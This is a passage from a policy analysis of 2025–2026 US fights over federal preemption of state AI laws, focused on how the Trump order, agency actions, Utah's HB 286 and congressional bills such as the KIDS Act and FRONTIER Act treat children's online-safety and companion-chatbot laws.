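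In its *Statement* (2025), Fairplay doubted the exemption because technology companies had promoted a preemption proposal earlier that year by saying it spared child-safety laws. Fairplay said that proposal would still have displaced state laws on addictive algorithms and children's data. It also argued that children suffer when states cannot protect their parents and caregivers from AI. No exemption for child-safety laws could meet that objection, since it concerns laws that protect adults. Fairplay asked Trump to rescind the order.

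James Steyer did not mention the exemption in Common Sense Media's *Comment on Executive Order* (2025). He called the order "an outrageous betrayal of the states" and accused the White House of holding broadband money hostage. He argued that AI rules should be able to begin in the states, as smoking bans and seatbelt rules did.

### Laws against AI-made child abuse images

Pfefferkorn agreed that section 8(b) formally limits only the recommendation, but she expected officials to apply it to the whole order. She was writing mainly about AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which dozens of states have outlawed. These laws mostly punish the person who makes or shares an image, so they cost AI companies little. They also fit federal policy, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in 2025, outlaws non-consensual sexual deepfakes of adults and minors. She added that suing states over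 such laws would be politically disastrous, and that agencies with limited staff would welcome a reason to ignore a large group of laws.

Section 7 is aimed at laws that alter truthful outputs, which could include a state law forbidding chatbots to give minors accurate information about suicide methods. Pfefferkorn thought the administration would probably leave such a law alone too.

Her case is much stronger for abuse images than for chatbots. Laws on companion chatbots regulate the companies, and some impose large costs, so her point about costs does not apply to them. The political risk and the staff shortage still apply, but both could change even if the order does not.

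### What the agencies had done by December 2026

The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In April the department moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups such as races and sexes. That argument does not obviously apply to a child-safety rule about suicidal teenagers.

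Commerce's list, its broadband conditions and the FTC's statement were all due on March 11, but none had appeared by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Commerce seems not to have published a list since, so it remains unclear whether it considers any child-safety law onerous. The broadband conditions concern about $21 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that in September NTIA, the Commerce agency in charge of the money, directed some of it to homes and businesses without service but said more guidance on non-deployment funds wasn't coming right away.

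The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in July, argues that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's answers away from what they reasonably expect, even when it does so to obey a state law. The FTC's announcement names Colorado's law as an example and mentions no child-safety law.

The reasoning could still extend to chatbot laws, since these also require companies to change a model's responses to users. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the FTC does not object to blocking illegal content, but a conversation that harms a suicidal teenager is not necessarily illegal. Companies would have a better defence if they cited the FTC's concession that honest disclosure may prevent deception, as SB 243 already requires them to publish details of their suicide protocols.

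One children's organisation, the National Center for Youth Law, did oppose the proposal, for a different reason. Its *Comment on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed AI Policy Statement* (2026) defends state laws against discriminatory AI systems and says the FTC is putting marginalised children and families at risk. Like Fairplay, the center was concerned about laws that help children but aren't child-safety laws.

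So far, the agencies seem to have left child-safety laws alone. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the White House had promised not to target state laws that protect children. In June, the story found no indication that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money, though the Justice Department had by then intervened against Colorado. This is weak evidence that the exemption works, because the agencies had done little against any state law. States also seemed undeterred, and introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

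In November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to lead its work on AI crimes and lawsuits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* that the new task force will absorb the unit that challenges state laws. It will also pursue fraud and foreign threats, which might leave less time for suing states.

### Utah's HB 286

The White House intervened more directly in Utah. HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have applied to developers of the largest AI models if they had annual revenue of at least $500 million. The substitute text in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) had two main parts. One required plans for catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping to make a biological weapon. The other covered chatbots with at least a million monthly users that minors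 were likely to use.

A developer that ran such a chatbot would have had to publish and follow a child protection plan. The plan would have had to explain how the company assessed and reduced the risk of the chatbot behaving toward a minor in ways that, if a human did the same, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. Companies would have had 15 days to report such incidents to the state. Fines could have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill would have covered ChatGPT, but probably not smaller companies such as Character.AI.

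The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, declares the administration "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" but gives no reasons. A source told Axios that White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over two weeks and urged him not to advance the bill, but had proposed no changes that would make it acceptable.

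Parents RISE!, an online safety group, asked the governor and legislative leaders to proceed with the bill. In their letter, quoted by News From The States, the parents called it "the bare minimum". More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states also wrote to Trump in protest. They cited the order's own child-safety exemption, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the memo showed that the administration's talk of protecting children was "lip service".

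The Utah House set the bill aside without a final vote. Its speaker, Mike Schultz, told reporters that legislators would keep studying the subject and that he understood the administration's concerns (Utah Public Radio, 2026). The White House probably contributed to the bill's failure, though other objections may have mattered too.

Section 8(b) did not forbid any of this, because it governs only the recommendation to Congress. The White House may have objected mainly to the rules on catastrophic risk. Sacks had criticised a similar California law, and other Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes advanced in the same session. If so, officials could have asked Fiefia to keep the child protection plan and remove the rest, but they refused to suggest any change. That refusal is good evidence that child-safety duties will not protect a broader AI bill from White House opposition, but much weaker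 evidence about how the White House would treat a bill that dealt only with children.

### The March 2026 framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the recommendation that section 8 required, a four-page framework for Congress that begins with children's safety. Duball's *Children's online safety, preemption highlight White House's AI policy recommendations* describes the framework's proposals for parental controls, limits on the use of children's data to train AI, and "commercially reasonable" age checks, which a parent's statement could satisfy.

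The framework asked Congress not to stop states from enforcing "their own generally applicable laws protecting children". Section 8(b) of the order had protected "State AI laws" that relate to child safety. The new wording is closer to Sacks's post than to the order, which matters for laws on companion chatbots because they are not generally applicable.

The framework did not directly propose to preempt chatbot laws either. According to Duball, it would bar states from regulating AI development, from holding developers responsible when someone else uses their product unlawfully, and from acting against the national strategy for AI dominance. Adam's Law, California's stricter successor to SB 243's rules for minors, requires a risk assessment before a new chatbot's release, so a company could argue that it regulates development. That argument is harder to make about SB 243's reminders to take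 a break, which might survive, but only because the framework's preemption did not extend to them.

The White House therefore did not follow its own order if it wanted Congress to preempt chatbot laws, because section 8(b) had ruled out proposing that. If it meant to leave those laws alone, "generally applicable" was a poor choice of words, especially after the dispute over the same phrase in June 2025.

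Steyer replied the same day in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), but did not discuss the phrase. He welcomed a role for Congress but said his organisation "fundamentally" disagreed with preempting state AI safety laws. He argued that Congress could set a floor and that states, which move faster, should remain free to build on it. A more carefully worded exemption would not have satisfied him, because he objected to any federal ceiling on AI safety laws.

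## Would new federal protections for children make preemption acceptable to the groups?

In 2026, supporters of preemption began offering federal protections for children in exchange for states losing some of their power to regulate AI. A few conservative groups were willing to consider this if federal law overrode state rules only where it replaced them. Many others wanted federal protections only as a floor that states could exceed. The House passed such a floor in June, but some critics opposed it because it had no duty of care.

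### Blackburn's package

In 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn said Congress should pass KOSA before preempting state AI laws. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes the bill she drafted in March 2026, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which combined preemption with KOSA and a duty of care for chatbot developers. It also included the GUARD Act, which would require age verification for chatbot users and ban minors from AI companions, and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness.

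By June, Blackburn and the White House were negotiating a smaller package. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the package would block state AI regulation for three years in exchange for KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification. But *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026) reports that Blackburn's office described the preemption as "subject-matter" preemption. States would then lose power only over the topics in the package.

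These versions would have left the states with very different powers. A three-year block could have suspended state laws on hiring algorithms, catastrophic risks and companion chatbots. Subject-matter preemption would have spared the laws on hiring algorithms and catastrophic risks. But because the package was mostly about children's online safety, preemption that looked narrow to the AI industry could still have displaced many of the laws that the child-safety groups cared about.

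The most detailed account is Mitchell (2026), *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats*, in the conservative Daily Signal. It reports that White House officials briefed four groups in June: the American Principles Project, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, NCOSE and the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN. Officials discussed preempting state laws that conflicted with KOSA or with the App Store Accountability Act, a bill to make app stores check ages and obtain parents' consent. They also discussed preempting "state GUARD Acts" and all state social-media protections, such as parental consent rules.

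That last phrase presumably meant state laws that keep minors away from companion chatbots, and Connecticut's law would be an obvious candidate. But the federal GUARD Act was apparently not in the June package, and the groups were still asking for it. If the package passed without it, Congress would displace some state chatbot laws and put nothing in their place.

Most of Mitchell's sources were anonymous, and a White House official told her that the meeting had produced no agreement and that the White House had no position on the proposals. Blackburn said preemption would cover only matters related to the package's child-safety bills. The broader version may have been only an opening offer, but it gave the groups good reason to wait for the text.

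### Who was open to the trade

According to Mitchell's sources, child-safety groups largely trusted Blackburn to produce a package that protected children, though some withheld their endorsement until they could read the preemption clause. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies came closest to stating conditions for accepting preemption. His organisation had signed the 2025 letter against the Blackburn–Cruz amendment. He said preemption "has to always be scoped to" the federal protections in the same bill, and that the institute would oppose anything broader.

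Under Cochrane's principle, KOSA could displace a state's duty of care for social media, but Congress could not displace a chatbot law without passing chatbot rules of its own. This position is coherent, but it limits only which subjects Congress takes over, so a weak federal rule could still replace a strong state one on the same subject. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI set a stricter condition when he criticised another bill that month, saying a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts" (quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Even that would not satisfy James Steyer of Common Sense Media, who objects to any federal ceiling.

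Others distrusted the trade because Meta seemed to like it. The company had reportedly dropped its opposition to the package, partly because of the preemption and partly because the app-store bill might shift some liability to Apple and Google. An advocate who had worked on KOSA told Mitchell that if Meta no longer objected, "it's a KOSA that I wouldn't want". A parent whose child had died by suicide called it "devastating" that the White House had not consulted bereaved families, and wanted a strong bill that left the states free to act.

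Several groups had already rejected preemption during a different negotiation. On May 21, Tech Oversight (2026) and 46 other organisations wrote to Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who was working on an AI bill with Republican Jay Obernolte of California. The signatories included Fairplay, Parents RISE!, ParentsTogether Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction and NCOSE. They urged her to "reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws" and offered to help with a federal baseline that left state laws in place.

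Within a month, NCOSE both signed a letter against any preemption and attended the White House briefing. The two actions are compatible, since a group can listen to an offer without accepting it. But Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies did not sign, so the letter doesn't show that every child-safety group rejected every possible trade.

### Objections from free-market groups

Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, wanted relief from state AI laws but thought these federal bills were too much to accept in return. He argued that KOSA did not define which design features cause anxiety, so cautious platforms would hide lawful speech and the FTC could punish speech the government disliked. He also objected that the app-store bill would make adults prove their age to download a weather app or a Bible, and that the NO FAKES Act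 would encourage platforms to delete satire. He wrote that parents already had tools from companies such as Apple, Meta and OpenAI.

A coalition led by the Taxpayers Protection Alliance sent similar objections to the Senate Commerce Committee. In *Coalition Warns KOSA and ASAA Would Endanger Privacy and Enable Censorship* (2026), the alliance says the two bills would force Americans to expose personal information to cybercriminals.

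The worry about the FTC is the most serious of these, and it extends beyond the right. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said in *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026) that he feared officials could use KOSA against LGBTQ+ young people. Loesel's confidence in parental tools is less convincing, because OpenAI promised linked accounts and alerts for parents only after teenagers had died.

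Loesel complained that the White House would get only narrow preemption in exchange for its concessions, while Cochrane would oppose anything broader. It is hard to see what wording could have satisfied both.

### The House's KIDS Act

The House worked on its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act, H.R. 7757). The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 28 to 24 in March, with every Democrat opposed, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. Preemption was one of the Democrats' objections. In February, 40 state attorneys general had raised the same concern about an earlier House version of KOSA and asked Congress to pass the Senate's version instead, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Urges Congress to Pass Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

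In late June the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, reached a compromise with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey. The new text allowed stricter state laws and added privacy protections for minors, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the text also contained no general preemption of state AI laws. The House passed it on June 29 by 267 to 117.

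The text in the Congressional Record requires chatbot companies to tell minors that they are talking to AI, give them crisis resources when they bring up suicide, and advise a break after three hours of uninterrupted use. Companies must also have reasonable policies on sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs. These rules are weaker than California's SB 243 in several ways. They do not require a protocol to prevent harmful content about suicide, and they define sexual exploitation by reference to federal crimes, which probably excludes much erotic role-play with a chatbot. They also protect only users under 17, so they would not have covered the 17-year-old in Georgia who died after confiding in ChatGPT.

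This would have been a large loss for states with companion-chatbot laws if it had barred them from setting stricter rules. If it only set a minimum, those states would lose little, and children in other states would gain some protection.

The main dispute was about social media. The Senate's KOSA would impose a duty of care that extends to depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The House version would require only "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on four subjects: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and similar products, and financial deception. Its sponsor, Representative Gus Bilirakis, told the House that the bill addressed eating disorders and self-harm, but neither is on the list. Trahan defended the compromise, saying its protections were "built to last" and courts would not strike them down immediately.

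Blackburn and her Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026). At an NCOSE briefing, the law professor Mary Graw Leary warned that social-media companies would use the bill to defend themselves in court. Her warning is plausible but probably overstated. The bill says that its list of harms does not create a duty of care, and a company's lawyers might cite that as evidence of what Congress intended. But the bill also expressly preserves state tort and product-liability law, which most families' lawsuits depend on.

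Free-speech groups disliked even this weaker bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that companies would start checking everyone's age, because the bill holds them responsible for minors they "should have known" about.

### Which of the attorneys general's objections survived

PYMNTS reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited the attorneys general when she voted against the KIDS Act. The 44 State Attorneys General (2026), from both parties, had written to congressional leaders on May 26 to oppose the bill. But they were criticising the committee's version, and the compromise appeared about four weeks later.

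The groups' main objection was that the bill would preempt conflicting state laws on pornography sites, online platforms, games and chatbots. The version that passed still does, but under section 704 nothing in the bill stops a state from enforcing a law that "provides greater protection to minors". This largely answers the objection. Washington's hourly reminders and California's two-hour daily limit would survive. The parts of SB 243 that protect adults would also survive, because they do not conflict with anything in the bill. Pallone told the House that he also intended to let states impose their own duty of care.

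A company could still dispute what counts as greater protection. For example, it might argue that alerting a parent to a suicidal teenager's conversation harms the teenager's privacy. But to succeed, it would first have to show that the state's rule conflicted with the federal one.

The attorneys general's other objections still applied:

- The bill disclaims a duty of care for social media and does not require those platforms to verify ages.
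- Platforms may carry out market research on minors if they use it solely to improve privacy, security, transparency or safety.
- A company is not a chatbot provider if its chat function is only "incidental" to its main service. Meta might try to use this exemption for chatbots inside Instagram.
- The FTC may intervene when a state sues under the federal law. While a federal case is pending, a state may not bring its own case under that law against the same company for the same violation.

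These are real weaknesses, but most matter less once the bill is a floor that states can exceed. A state could write its own duty of care or close the chatbot exemption, and the limit on lawsuits applies only to cases brought under the federal law. Children in states that had not acted would still be exposed to the gaps.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office listed the main laws affected as California's training-data disclosure rules, part of its watermarking law, and the California, New York and Illinois laws on the safety of the most advanced models. None of these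 is mainly a child-protection law.

The draft was therefore narrower than the signatories of the May letter had feared. They had listed Massachusetts's ban on sexual deepfakes as a law at risk, but that ban punishes people who misuse AI and would probably have survived. More than 130 organisations, including the Young People's Alliance, still asked Congress to reject the draft. In Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), Colin McGlynn argued that the draft would block the state laws that protect minors from chatbots that flirt with them or push them towards suicide.

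Most companion-chatbot laws regulate products that companies offer to the public, but development and deployment are hard to separate. Connecticut's law depends partly on what a chatbot is foreseeably capable of doing, which depends largely on its training. A company could reasonably have argued that such a law regulates development, and the draft apparently had no specific exemption for child protection to settle the matter.

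The bill that followed in July was narrower still. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risks. The bill-tracking service BillTrack50 says the bill preempts new state obligations on developers in those areas but preserves states' authority to protect minors. PRIA, which summarises legislation for households, adds that states could still enforce general laws and regulate those who use or deploy AI.

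The FRONTIER Act mostly does not address child safety, and it does not offer the groups new protections for children in exchange for preemption. For example, it would probably preempt the catastrophic-risk rules in Utah's failed HB 286, but the bill's child protection plans would have a good chance of surviving.

| | Length of preemption | What it displaces | Treatment of child-protection laws | Who decides whether a law survives |
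|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn package, June (as reported) | Three years in one account | All state AI regulation, or only the package's subjects | Federal protections replace some of them | Not settled |
| KIDS Act, as passed by the House | Permanent | State laws that conflict with the bill | Survive if they give minors "greater protection" | Courts |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Three years | State laws specifically on AI development | No specific exemption reported; laws on use and deployment survive | Presumably courts |
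| FRONTIER Act, July | No time limit reported | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk | Savings clause for the protection of minors | Presumably courts |

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by early December. Blackburn's package seems never to have reached the Senate as a single bill, but KOSA advanced without it. Parents rallied for KOSA at the Capitol in May, and Ted Cruz promised them a vote in the Senate Commerce Committee (The Washington Times, 2026). On August 5 the committee approved Blackburn's revised version of KOSA by voice vote, along with bills on chatbots, young people's privacy when using AI, and AI toys (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, confirms that KOSA still contained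 its duty of care.

KOSA then had 75 supporters in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). That is more than enough to overcome a filibuster, so its sponsors did not need to trade away state AI laws to win votes there. The House was the greater obstacle. It did not pass an earlier KOSA that the Senate had approved 91 to 3 in 2024, and in June it chose a version without the duty of care. The full Senate has apparently not voted on either KOSA or the KIDS Act since the summer. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by September.

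In November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. Any of these bills that does not pass before the current Congress ends will expire and must be reintroduced. Pallone, who negotiated the federal floor in the KIDS Act, is in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, who opposed both the 2025 moratorium and the House's weaker version of KOSA, is in line to chair Senate Commerce.

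A federal floor with a duty of care therefore has a better chance than before, and a broad ban on state AI laws has a worse one. But Trump can veto a bill that lacks the preemption he wants, so the White House could offer the same trade again.
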